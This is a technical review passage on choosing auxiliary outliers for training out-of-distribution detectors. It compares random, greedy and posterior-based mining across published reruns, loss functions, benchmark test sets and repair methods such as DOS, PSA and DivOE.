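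This explanation means the theorem's large gain over using all the data may not carry over to outlier mining. Dohmatob describes the slower rate as typical of losses without an exponential tail, such as squared error. The rejection-class loss has an exponential tail, and the energy loss ignores outliers beyond its margin, so neither penalizes an outlier for being too easy to reject. Outlier mining also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions that the selection rule uses the true boundary, that no labels are false, and that test data come from the training distribution.

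The advice reverses when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Dohmatob proves that it is then best to keep the *easiest* examples, about 54% of the data if the selection direction is perfect. *BWS* (2024) shows a similar reversal for classification by linear regression. Examples far from the boundary are better when the subset is much smaller than √(d/ln d), and examples near it are better when the subset is much larger than d² ln d. With d = 400 features, those limits are about 8 and 960,000. POEM selects 50,000 outliers per epoch, which is between the limits, so the result wouldn't determine which kind to prefer even if it applied to outliers.

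Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, drop the assumption of a perfect selector. They score unlabelled examples with a surrogate model, which is closer to what a half-trained detector does. Favouring uncertain examples works well in many settings, and a selected subset can train a better model than the full sample. But taking the very hardest examples can fail badly, and a more accurate surrogate doesn't always select better data. Selecting too few examples also does harm. In the linear model of *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), keeping only examples near a selector's boundary reduces the data needed up to a point, but pruning further lowers accuracy.

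Most theory specific to outlier exposure addresses questions other than how to choose hard outliers. Wan and colleagues prove theorems about the target prediction for each outlier and leave weighting the outliers to future work. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, analyse how much of the space of possible OOD inputs the outliers cover. They bound the detection error by a sum of terms, including the worst error on real OOD inputs among all detectors that do as well as possible on the training distribution. Adding new kinds of outlier rules out some of those detectors, so this term cannot increase.

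By the same reasoning, when mining discards outliers, it can enlarge the set of detectors that fit the training data but never shrink it, so this term of the bound can rise but not fall. The term stays the same if every detector that fits the hard outliers also rejects the discarded ones, as a tight boundary does in Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional picture. A neural network's boundary may be less regular, and the network may accept a distant region that none of the hard outliers came from. Yao and colleagues compare upper bounds rather than actual errors, so their theorem cannot show how often this happens.

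## Do a few hard outliers beat many random ones?

Published results conflict. Ming and colleagues found that 50,000 outliers per epoch chosen by POEM trained a better detector than 150,000 random ones. Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the clustering method in *DOS*, reran the older selection rules. Random outliers beat greedy mining in all five of their matched comparisons and beat POEM in one of two. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the outlier pool and in how each team prepared its test images.

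### What a fair test holds fixed

To measure the effect of selection, a study should compare detectors that differ only in how they choose outliers, keeping the loss, pool, network, training schedule and number of outliers per epoch the same. Many comparisons also change the loss. For example, the comparison behind POEM's headline figures is between POEM with the energy loss and NTOM with a rejection class.

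The loss alone can matter as much as the selection rule. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on random outliers with each of the three usual losses. In the ImageNet-10 setup, ten ImageNet classes are the ID data and the other 990 are the pool.

| Loss, with random outliers | CIFAR-100, TI-300K | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 47.1 | 10.0 | 23.8 |
| Energy | 37.7 | 9.4 | 36.5 |
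| Rejection class | 39.9 | 7.6 | 28.5 |

(All figures are average FPR95, in percent.)

The best loss differs from column to column, and the gap between the best and worst losses ranges from 2.4 to 12.7 points. In the POEM paper's own tests on CIFAR-100, POEM beat random outliers with the same loss by 4.1 points. When a comparison changes both the loss and the selection method, an improvement from the loss can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of mining, or the change in loss can hide a real benefit of mining.

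*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) found even larger differences between losses on a practical task, classifying diseases of apple leaves. Shah trained with 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify. On photographs of flowers, the most leaf-like of the three OOD test sets, AUROC was 82.6% with the uniform loss, 95.2% with the energy loss and 99.9% with a rejection class. The rejection-class model also started from different weights, so its higher AUROC may not be due to the loss alone. These results don't show whether a few hard outliers beat many random ones, because Shah ran no comparison with random ones. The images were also chosen because they were hard for ImageNet classifiers, and they were not necessarily hard for a classifier of apple leaves.

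A comparison between mined and random outliers also depends on whether it matches the number scored or the number used in training. POEM scores 400,000 candidates per epoch and trains on 50,000 of them. A baseline that trains on 50,000 random outliers matches the number used in training but does no scoring. Scoring an image takes only a forward pass through the network, roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it. With the computation POEM uses for scoring, the baseline could train on about 130,000 more random outliers per epoch. Nearly all published comparisons match the number of outliers used in training, so the mining method uses more computation than the baseline.

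### Three times as many random outliers

Ming and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 comes closest to matching computation. Tripling the number of random outliers, with nothing else changed, lowered FPR95 from 19.25% to 19.19%, compared with 15.14% for POEM.

Tripling the number of random outliers raised AUROC 45% of the way to POEM's, so it did improve the general ranking of ID above OOD inputs. It hardly helped at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

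We would also expect tripling the sample to help little in this setup, because ImageNet-RC has only 1.28 million source images. If training draws 50,000 fresh outliers per epoch, 100 epochs use 5 million, so each source image appears about four times, in different crops. With 150,000 per epoch, each appears about twelve times, so the larger sample mostly repeats the same sources and adds few new kinds of image. The test is therefore good evidence that drawing more from the same pool is a poor substitute for selection, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a broader pool.

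In Li and Vasconcelos's CIFAR-100 tests, a resampled tenth of ImageNet beat the whole pool. This result also supports selection, although the tenth included some easy outliers.

### The same rules in other hands

For CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues used a DenseNet-101, as Ming and colleagues did, and trained it for 100 epochs with as many outliers as ID images in each epoch. The loss and the pool are the same within each row of the table. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues spent ten epochs fine-tuning CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and captions from the web.

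| ID data and pool | Loss | Random | Greedy | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | Rejection class | 39.9 | 50.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | Energy | 37.7 | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | Rejection class | 7.6 | 8.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | Energy | 9.4 | – | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-10, other 990 classes | Rejection class | 28.5 | 52.6 | – |
| The same, with CLIP | Rejection class | 5.7 | 7.4 | – |

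(All figures are average FPR95, in percent.)

With TI-300K, both mining rules did clearly worse than random selection overall, and they did worse on each of the six test sets. For greedy selection with a rejection class, the difference on SVHN was only 0.6 points, and LSUN-resize and iSUN, two closely related sets of scenes, account for more than two thirds of the gap. POEM's worst result was on SVHN, where it accepted 63.4% of the house numbers, compared with 20.6% for the detector trained with random outliers.

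Something failed outright in the training run that produced the 84.7% figure for greedy selection with the energy loss, so that figure doesn't show how much hard outliers typically hurt detection. The detector's AUROC was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers, using the energy as its score, got 72.4% and 81.9% on the same two measures. POEM's detector, by contrast, was still much better than one trained without outliers.

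With ImageNet-RC, greedy and random selection differ by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues report the variation between runs only for their own method, whose FPR95 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points with this pool and 1.36 with TI-300K. In the POEM paper, POEM's standard deviation over five runs with ImageNet-RC was 1.16. The 10-point difference between greedy and random selection with TI-300K is almost certainly not chance.

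POEM's win in the fourth row agrees with the originally reported results. It lowered FPR95 by about a quarter relative to random outliers, compared with about a fifth in the original tests. But the improvement comes entirely from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 34.0% to 18.6%. Summed over the other five test sets, POEM's FPR95 was slightly higher (22.9 against 22.3). Random outliers did better still on SVHN, at 14.5%, when used with a rejection class instead of the energy loss. So in this rerun, POEM mostly fixed the energy loss's weakness on house numbers with random outliers, which changing the loss also fixed.

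With CLIP, greedy selection was again behind, but by less than two points, and by only 0.4 on one of the four test sets. CLIP's features already separate most of these images. The best score that needed no outliers gave an FPR95 of 9.5%, so the choice of selection rule could make little difference.

### A large gap in FPR95 and a small one in AUROC

On ImageNet-10, greedy selection did much worse than random selection on FPR95 (52.6% against 28.5%) but only slightly worse on AUROC (94.6% against 95.8%).

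A simple model reproduces both pairs of numbers fairly well. Suppose a detector scores 93% of ID images above every OOD image and scatters the other 7% evenly among the OOD images. A scattered image outscores a random OOD image half the time, so AUROC is 96.5%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to let in two sevenths of the scattered ones and therefore two sevenths of the OOD images, so FPR95 is 29%. If the detector scatters 10% of ID images instead, AUROC falls only to 95%, but the threshold has to let in half of the OOD images, and FPR95 rises to 50%.

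In this model, 3% of the ID images account for the entire difference. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If the ID test set was the validation images for ten classes, 3% is 15 images.

The 24-point difference matters to someone who needs to accept 95% of ID inputs, but it exaggerates how much the two detectors differ in separating ID from OOD images in general. The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. ReAct clips unusually large activations in an ordinary classifier and uses no outliers. In the same tests, its FPR95 of 31.4% was far better than greedy selection's, but its AUROC of 93.0% was worse.

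Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the ImageNet-10 pool. As it grew from a quarter of the 990 classes' images to all of them, greedy selection's FPR95 fell steadily: 66.2%, 60.6%, 56.0%, 52.6%. Halving POEM's candidates in its authors' own tests had likewise raised its error, so both rules seem to need plenty of material to choose from. Each increase helped greedy selection less than the one before, however, and it ended far behind random selection, whose FPR95 stayed between 26% and 30%. (The random figures need some caution. The value 26.12 appears for two different methods in that table and 29.87 appears three times, which looks like a copying error.)

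### How far to trust each team's reruns

Both teams had a new method to promote, and both trained the competing methods themselves. This can distort the results even without bad faith, because a team knows its own method well and tunes its settings more carefully, while it usually runs a competitor's method with the published defaults.

Jiang and colleagues say they used default parameters throughout. POEM's defaults were chosen for ImageNet-RC and include 400,000 candidates per epoch, more than TI-300K contains. NTOM's default is unclear. Chen and colleagues skipped the hardest half of the candidates on CIFAR-100, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe greedy selection as taking the outliers with the highest predictive confidence. The original NTOM also drew fresh candidates from 79 million images, but with TI-300K it can only reuse the same 300,000. The reruns are a fair test of what a user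 would get by applying these methods to a small pool without retuning them, but a less fair test of whether choosing hard outliers helps.

Results for SOFL and CCU, two older methods that train on random outliers, show how unstable such reruns can be. In the tests by Ming and colleagues with ImageNet-RC and CIFAR-100, both had an FPR95 of about 19.3%, practically the same as the energy loss with random outliers. When Jiang and colleagues reran the methods with the same pool, ID data and type of network, the energy loss improved to 9.4%, but SOFL and CCU got worse, to about 43%. Different test images alone can't explain why some methods' errors halved while others' doubled, so the two teams must have trained SOFL and CCU differently.

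Training length may also favour some methods over others. Jiang and colleagues observed that detectors trained with random and greedy outliers were still improving when training stopped at epoch 100, while those trained with their own method had levelled off much earlier. Ming and colleagues report that POEM's lead over the other methods stops growing at around epoch 85, and suggest that longer training might cause overfitting. Neither team trained the slower methods until they stopped improving.

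The findings that deserve the most weight are those that did not help the team reporting them. Jiang and colleagues had no reason to want POEM to beat random outliers, but found that it did with ImageNet-RC. A strong NTOM result would have made Ming and colleagues' improvement more impressive, but they found that NTOM's greedy mining was no better than random outliers on CIFAR-100. Both teams therefore agree that POEM improves on random selection on CIFAR-100 with this pool, and that NTOM does not.

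The main result in NTOM's favour comes from Chen and colleagues, who proposed it. When they added mining to training on perturbed outliers, FPR95 on clean images from the CIFAR-100 benchmark fell by 19 points. They used the full TinyImages pool and a tuned skip fraction. Neither later team tried that combination, so the original result and the reruns can both be right.

### What the six test sets can show

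With ImageNet-RC as the pool, three of the six usual test sets barely separate the methods. In the reruns by Jiang and colleagues, all three losses with random outliers and every mining rule had an FPR95 of at most 0.6% on LSUN-crop, LSUN-resize and iSUN. The six-set average is therefore about half the average over the other three sets, SVHN, Textures and Places365. On those three, random outliers with a rejection class average 15.0%, greedy ones 15.8% and POEM 13.8%. Greedy selection is slightly better than random on SVHN and Textures but about five points worse on Places365, so dropping Places365 would put greedy ahead of random.

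Overlap between the pool and the test images probably helps explain the zeros. LSUN's ten categories include churches, restaurants and bridges, and ImageNet has classes for all three. LSUN-resize and ImageNet-RC also both consist of shrunken photographs, which may share resizing artifacts. With random outliers and a rejection class, FPR95 on LSUN-resize was 0.0% when the pool was ImageNet-RC and 38.1% when it was TI-300K.

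Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results with TI-300K to its small size, but their ImageNet-10 experiment makes it doubtful that size is the full explanation. Cutting the auxiliary pool in that experiment to a quarter left about 320,000 images, close to the size of TI-300K, and raised their method's FPR95 by only 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, switching from ImageNet-RC to TI-300K raised it by 21 points. These results come from different datasets, but they suggest that the pool's content matters more than its size.

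Overlap between the auxiliary pool and the test outliers could favour random selection. If the pool already contains scenes like those in the test, a detector only has to train on a fair share of them, which a random sample provides. A mining rule may drop those scenes once the network can easily identify them as outliers. Hard outliers should be most useful for inputs that the pool does not cover, where the detector has to rely on a tight boundary around the in-distribution data. The usual benchmark contains few clear cases of that kind.

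Preparation of the test images causes a further problem. Ming and colleagues published results for their released POEM model on each test set, which makes it possible to compare them with the rerun:

| FPR95 on CIFAR-100, pool ImageNet-RC | POEM, released model | POEM, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN-crop | 49.85 | 0.1 |
| Places365 | 5.92 | 19.5 |
| SVHN | 15.52 | 18.6 |
| Textures | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| LSUN-resize | 0.00 | 0.0 |
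| iSUN | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.06 | 6.9 |

Training the models separately could explain differences of a few points, like those on SVHN and Textures, but not a difference between 50% and almost zero. Jiang and colleagues say in an appendix that they cut off the black border on LSUN-crop images "for a fair and realistic comparison". They also used a fixed list of Places365 images from Chen and colleagues. If Ming and colleagues left the border on and drew a different sample of Places365, the two teams tested on different images under the same dataset names. Using the rerun's figures for just these two sets lowers the released model's average from 12.06% to 6.0%, close to the rerun's 6.9%.

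The black border also explains POEM's failure on LSUN-crop more simply than traces of resizing do. Few training outliers are likely to have had such a border, so the detector had little chance to learn to reject images with one.

This weakens POEM's original result. A 4.1-point lead in the average over six test sets could come from a lead of about 25 points on just one of them. For the released CIFAR-100 model, LSUN-crop contributes 69% of the total error. Ming and colleagues give no such breakdown for the detectors trained with random or greedy outliers, so their main comparison may partly measure how each detector reacts to black borders.

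### Harder and cleaner tests

Recent work has rarely repeated the comparison between random, greedy and posterior selection. The two 2025 papers that retrained ATOM are about attacks on detectors. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* replaces random outliers with mined ones, but sorts them by whether they resemble common or rare ID classes, not by how hard they are. Other recent papers are more useful as evidence about the tests.

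Several of them favour near-OOD tests, in which the OOD inputs resemble the ID classes. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with shared classes removed. Images of house numbers and textures count as far-OOD. Hard outliers might help most with near-OOD inputs, since both are easy to mistake for ID data.

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) report only near-OOD results, following a shared benchmark suite called OpenOOD. Their method uses no outlier pool and makes artificial outliers by blending the network's features for images of two different ID classes. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUROC of 83.1%, beating outlier exposure and three other methods that train on real outliers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, they claim a lead only over methods without real outliers. Their main tables leave out NTOM and POEM, so the results don't show whether mining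 would have closed the gap. But a best score of 83% leaves much more room for a selection rule to improve results than the 98% that several methods reach on the usual six sets.

Gains on far-OOD inputs may not carry over to near-OOD ones. Wan and colleagues changed the target prediction for each outlier, not the choice of outliers. This lowered outlier exposure's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 9.11 points for far-OOD inputs but by only 0.64 for near-OOD inputs. The two gains were almost equal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. The usual six test sets contain no near-OOD data of this kind, so NTOM and POEM could have a similar gap that their results on those sets don't show.

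Drawing ID data and outliers from the same source also makes the task harder, because the detector can't rely on differences in how people collected or resized the images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. Plain outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 69.17% in this setup. The paper's method lowers this to 63.57% but also lowers AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%, so the better detector again depends on the measure.

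The strictest separation of training outliers from test data is in time series. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses each of 158 datasets in turn as the ID data. Near-OOD series come from the same type of signal as the ID data, such as another set of heart recordings, and far-OOD series come from a different type. A model tested on near-OOD data trains only on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa.

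Under this rule, outliers help much less than they do on the image benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, random outliers from ImageNet-RC cut the energy score's FPR95 from 72.4% to 9.4%. On series with several channels, outliers cut the near-OOD FPR95 of the time-series paper's own method from 6.05% to 4.94% but raised its far-OOD FPR95 from 3.30% to 4.21%. Blending outliers with other training examples to make them more varied lowered far-OOD FPR95 to 3.03%. Standard outlier exposure did worse than an ordinary classifier on near-OOD series, with an FPR95 of 76.06% against 62.54%. The paper cites ATOM and POEM but doesn't test them. If random outliers lower FPR95 by about a point when the pool is properly separate, a selection rule would need to improve on them more than slightly to be worth using.

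In *AP-OOD*'s tests on text, AUROC kept improving as the number of random outliers rose from zero to 10,000, which is a reason to doubt that such outliers always stop helping early. The detector works on top of a frozen model that summarizes news articles, and its outliers are passages from C4, a large crawl of the web. POEM's tests used far more outliers, at 50,000 images per epoch, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that more random outliers still help when the pool is small. A team with only a few thousand outliers would probably gain more from collecting others than from ranking those it has.

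## Why can the hardest outliers do harm, and what repairs have been tried?

Greedy selection did worse than random selection in all five matched comparisons in *DOS*, three times by ten points of FPR95 or more. This could have several causes. Some of the hardest candidates may be false outliers, which the network ought to accept. The hardest candidates may also be so similar to one another that they cover only part of the boundary. In some pools, even the hardest candidates lie far from the ID data, so ranking them helps little. Researchers have proposed repairs for each problem, but they have tested the repairs more thoroughly than the explanations.

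### What the skip fraction reveals about false outliers

The main evidence on false outliers comes from varying ATOM's skip fraction q, the share of candidates it skips, starting with the hardest. Chen and colleagues trained ATOM with five values of q on each of three ID datasets, using TinyImages as the pool. The table gives the average FPR95 on clean OOD images, in percent. The last row shows a detector trained with the same perturbations on random outliers.

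| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |
| Random outliers | – | 2.65 | 51.50 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, moving from q = 0 to q = 0.125 replaces the 50,000 hardest candidates with easier ones. This change lowered FPR95 by 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by about half a point on CIFAR-10, so something about the hardest eighth of the candidates was harming detection.

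On SVHN, the hardest candidates were the most useful. Skipping the hardest eighth raised FPR95 from 0.07% to 1.30% on clean images, and from 5.47% to 34.97% on corrupted ones. Chen and colleagues treat SVHN, unlike the CIFAR datasets, as having no overlap with TinyImages. They conclude that the hardest outliers help unless the pool contains ID data, in which case they do harm.

Their results with ImageNet-RC, where they expect few false outliers, are consistent with this: q = 0 was the best setting for all three ID datasets. At that setting, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 15.49% with ImageNet-RC and 44.38% with TinyImages. Ming and colleagues' results with ImageNet-RC are also consistent with this.

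These experiments directly tested the effect of skipping the hardest candidates, but the explanation that false outliers caused the harm is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not count how many of the skipped images belonged to CIFAR classes. SVHN and ImageNet-RC differ from the CIFAR and TinyImages combination in other ways. For example, SVHN's house numbers look unlike most photographs, so the detector's task is easier from the start.

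The last row of the table suggests that false outliers are only part of the explanation. Setting q to 0 should put more false outliers into training than random selection does, yet on CIFAR-100 it gave a lower FPR95 (44.38% against 51.50%). The hardest candidates may therefore include both useful and harmful images. Even the easiest quarter of the candidates did 13 points better than random outliers, possibly because a random sample includes some of the harmful images and the easiest quarter probably doesn't. But each figure comes from a single training run.

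For CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues chose q = 0.5, which skips the harder half of the candidates. This value had the best validation average mainly because it did better on corrupted images (89.28%, compared with 96.22% for q = 0.125; lower is better). On clean images alone, q = 0.25 did best in validation, while q = 0.125 did best on the test set, where it beat q = 0.5 by 5.4 points.

### How a false outlier raises FPR95

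False outliers can raise FPR95 even if the scores of OOD inputs don't change. Training on them makes the network assign a higher rejection probability to the ID images they resemble. The threshold must then rise to keep accepting 95% of ID images, so more OOD inputs fall below it and are accepted.

Suppose that 1% of the 400,000 candidates are false outliers, and that all 4,000 belong to ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100. If the network cannot distinguish them from CIFAR images, all of them may rank among the 100,000 hardest. With q = 0, they then make up 4% of the outliers. The ten classes make up 10% of the ID data. When the two losses have equal weight, the ideal rejection probability for images of these classes is

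0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10) = 0.29

The threshold may reject only 5% of ID images, so it cannot reject all ten classes and has to be above 0.29. The detector then accepts every OOD input that scores below 0.29. If the outliers were chosen at random instead of by greedy mining, 1% of them would be false, and the threshold would only have to be above 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.09.

The damage depends on how unevenly the false outliers are spread across the classes. If they came equally from all hundred classes, they would raise the scores of all ID images by a similar amount, and the ranking of ID images against OOD inputs would change much less.

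### Separating ID images from outliers in a mixed pool

A skip fraction removes candidates by rank, whether or not they are false outliers. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to identify the ID images in the pool and make use of them. Their method, PSA, first trains for 30 epochs on labelled ID data alone. It then scores the pool by negative energy, which is high for images that look in-distribution, and sorts the images into three groups:

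- **ID images** score above the 90th percentile of the labelled ID data. PSA adds them to the training set, labelled with the network's predicted class.
- **Outliers** score below a lower percentile, the 30th for CIFAR-10 and the 10th for CIFAR-100.
- **Unconfident images** score in between, and PSA leaves them out of training.

PSA repeats the sorting every epoch with the same two thresholds. At the end, it retrains the network on the final groups. It also adds a loss that pulls together the network's features for images of the same class, treating all outliers as one extra class.

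In this work's benchmark, the auxiliary pool (Tiny ImageNet) and several test sets contain images of ID classes. The benchmark labels test images as ID or OOD by what they show, so a cat from another dataset counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A detector that has learned to reject every photograph from outside CIFAR will therefore do badly. The usual benchmark can hide this error.

On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 50.53%, worse than the 46.03% of a classifier trained without the pool. PSA's FPR95 was 13.06%. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 80.06%, compared with 60.37% for PSA.

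Peng and colleagues tested the unconfident group by removing it, so that every image in the pool had to count as either ID or outlier. FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.06% to 20.49%. But PSA also gains extra training images for the ID classes, from a source that resembles some of the test images, so cleaner outliers can't explain all of its large lead over outlier exposure.

Another of their comparisons is relevant to NTOM's skip fraction, q, which sets a cutoff by rank rather than by score. They tried a version of PSA that sorted the pool by softmax confidence and took fixed shares from each end. Its FPR95 was 18.58%, compared with 14.93% for a version with fixed confidence thresholds. They attribute the difference to the fixed shares, which select too many images at some times and too few at others. If the same holds for NTOM, a cutoff on the rejection probability should work better than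 q.

PSA still needs some hard outliers. With the upper threshold at the 90th percentile, Peng and colleagues varied the lower one:

| Percentile of ID scores below which an image counts as an outlier | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.07 |
| 5 | 19.34 |
| 10 | 13.69 |
| 30 | 13.06 |
| 50 | 14.19 |

The images at the 0th percentile scored lower than every labelled ID image. They are probably all genuine outliers, but training on them left the detector no better than a classifier trained without outliers. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images puts its threshold at the 5th percentile, so the images between the 5th and 10th percentiles are roughly those it would wrongly accept by a small margin. Adding them lowered FPR95 by almost six points. This supports mining near the boundary, as POEM does, while leaving out images that the model accepts with high confidence.

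PSA can also add images to the ID data with the wrong label. If the network is nearly certain that a photograph of a school bus shows a truck, PSA may add it as a truck. Such errors are a likely reason the upper threshold matters so much. Lowering it from the 90th percentile to the 60th, with the lower threshold at the 10th, raised FPR95 from 13.69% to 85.33%.

### Gentler training on outliers that resemble an ID class

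Other repairs change what the network learns from each outlier without changing how outliers are selected. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) addresses genuine outliers that share attributes with an ID class, as a school bus shares wheels and a windscreen with a truck. If training suppresses every class output on the bus, the network may also respond less to wheels on real trucks. The paper's method, MVOL, uses a loss that avoids suppressing these responses indiscriminately. "Mining" in the title refers to attributes, not examples. On CIFAR-100, a version that distils an ensemble of models into one lowered FPR95 by 6.34% relative to a single model.

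The paper also mixes different amounts of ID data into the auxiliary pool. This is a more direct way to study false outliers than changing q, because the experimenter knows how many false outliers the pool contains. Running NTOM and POEM on such pools would show how much of the harm from hard outliers comes from contamination.

AOE, the softer-target method of Wan and colleagues, could also limit the damage from false outliers. It creates a target by dividing the network's logits by a temperature T before the softmax. T is learned during training and stays between 1 and 10. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck gives an outlier the logits 0, 0 and 4. Its probability for "truck" is 0.96. At T = 4 the logits become 0, 0 and 1, so the target for "truck" is 0.58 rather than the uniform 0.33. If the target stays fixed during the update, the gradient for the truck logit is 0.96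 − 0.58, or about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for the uniform target.

If the image is a real truck, AOE therefore reduces the harm from each update by about 40%. It also reduces what the detector learns from a school bus with the same logits by 40%, because it can't distinguish the two. Wan and colleagues' pool for the CIFAR experiments shares no classes with CIFAR, so the improvements they report can't come from handling false outliers. AOE could plausibly be extended to that purpose, but their results don't test this.

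### Too many outliers of one kind

Greedy selection ranks each candidate separately, so it can fill a batch with similar outliers that the model gets wrong in the same way. In *DOS*, Jiang and colleagues grouped TI-300K into six clusters, using features from a network pre-trained on downsampled ImageNet, and found that greedy selection took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another.

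They then tested the effect of variety by training one detector on outliers from a single cluster and another on equal numbers from all six. The second detector had a much lower FPR95. With the first, more OOD inputs scored close to ID data.

This is direct evidence that extreme concentration does harm. It is weaker evidence about greedy selection, which still took outliers from every cluster. Jiang and colleagues also compared greedy selection with equal numbers per cluster, rather than with each cluster's share of the pool. Random selection would also be uneven if the clusters differed in size.

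Their method, DOS (diverse outlier sampling), forces the selection to spread out. It repeats these steps for every training batch of 64 ID images:

1. Take a group of candidates from the pool and compute their features and rejection probabilities with the current network.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length.
3. Group the candidates into 64 clusters with k-means, which places each point with the nearest cluster centre.
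4. Select the candidate with the lowest rejection probability in each cluster.
5. Train on the 64 ID images and the 64 selected outliers with the rejection-class loss.

If an epoch goes through TI-300K once, each group has about 384 candidates, or six per cluster on average, so DOS compares each candidate with only a few similar ones.

For a smaller example, suppose there are eight candidates in four clusters, and the method has to select four.

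| Cluster | Rejection probabilities | Greedy selects | DOS selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | all three | 0.02 |
| Farm machinery | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Beaches | 0.90, 0.97 | none | 0.90 |
| Printed text | 0.995 | none | 0.995 |

Greedy selection exerts about twice as much total push on the rejection output, 3.55 compared with 1.79, but its batch contains no examples that train the network to reject beaches or text. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller difference in difficulty than in this example. The outliers DOS selected had rejection probabilities comparable to those from greedy selection and were much more varied.

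Normalizing the features matters because k-means measures straight-line distance, which depends on the length of a feature vector as well as its direction. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 10 are 9 apart, while two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart, even though their images may have little in common. Without normalization, k-means would tend to group images by how strongly the network responds to them instead of by what they show. Normalized features gave better detection than raw features, softmax probabilities and two other kinds of processed features.

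### What DOS achieved

With TI-300K as the pool for CIFAR-100, DOS had an average FPR95 of 24.4%, compared with 39.9% for randomly chosen outliers with the same loss. With ImageNet-RC as the pool, the figures were 3.2% and 7.6%. On ImageNet-10, they were 20.7% and 28.5%. DOS also lowered FPR95 when training used the energy loss, from 37.7% to 29.4% with TI-300K.

About two thirds of the improvement with TI-300K came from LSUN-resize and iSUN, the two scene sets that had accounted for most of greedy selection's losses. On Places365, DOS did worse than random outliers (59.6% against 54.9%). On ImageNet-10, random outliers came closer to DOS with the uniform loss than with a rejection class. With the uniform loss, their FPR95 was 23.8%, three points higher than DOS's, and their AUROC was nearly the same (96.72% against 96.76%).

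Variety alone doesn't explain these results. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of grouping the candidates on ImageNet-10. A version of k-means designed for normalized vectors gave an FPR95 of 24.1%. Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest clusters, gave 38.4%. K-means++ seeding, which only picks well-separated starting points, gave 48.2%. The last two did worse than random outliers, even though they are also meant to spread out the selection. But using fewer clusters made DOS worse, as expected if variety matters.

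DOS may also work partly by limiting false outliers. If the pool contains a tight group of real trucks, greedy selection can take all of them, while DOS takes at most one from each cluster. TI-300K may well contain such images, so results with that pool cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The ImageNet-10 pool excludes the ID classes and should contain few false outliers, but greedy selection did badly there too, so concentration is a more likely cause in that case.

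Jiang and colleagues don't report a version of DOS that takes a *random* outlier from each cluster, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing hard outliers and how much from clustering.

### When nothing in the pool is near the boundary

A selection rule can only choose outliers that are in the pool. Suppose the ID data lie between 0 and 1 on a line and every outlier lies at 10 or beyond. Any boundary between 1 and 10 separates them perfectly. The best any selection rule can do is choose the outlier at 10, but a detector with its boundary at 9 will still accept an OOD input at 5.

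*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes creating harder outliers from the ones available. Its method, DivOE, fine-tunes a trained classifier on ID data and outliers. In each batch, it changes the pixels of some outliers to raise the outlier loss, using the same kind of repeated gradient step as ATOM, and leaves the other outliers unaltered. In the example above, if DivOE can move a point by 2, it moves the outlier at 10 to 8, which rules out every boundary beyond 8.

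Unlike ATOM, DivOE is meant to improve detection of unaltered inputs. The table shows how its average FPR95 varies with the share of outliers it perturbs, using Tiny ImageNet as the pool.

| Outliers perturbed | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76 | 27.67 |
| Half | 11.66 | 24.80 |
| All | 22.05 | 43.18 |

Perturbing half of the outliers improved results by two to three points, but perturbing all of them made results far worse than perturbing none. This is one of the cleaner tests of whether training can be too hard, because the source images and the loss stay the same. It suggests that a detector needs some easy outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues had found when they gave difficult outliers more weight. The network may instead have learned to recognise the perturbations themselves, which no test image contains.

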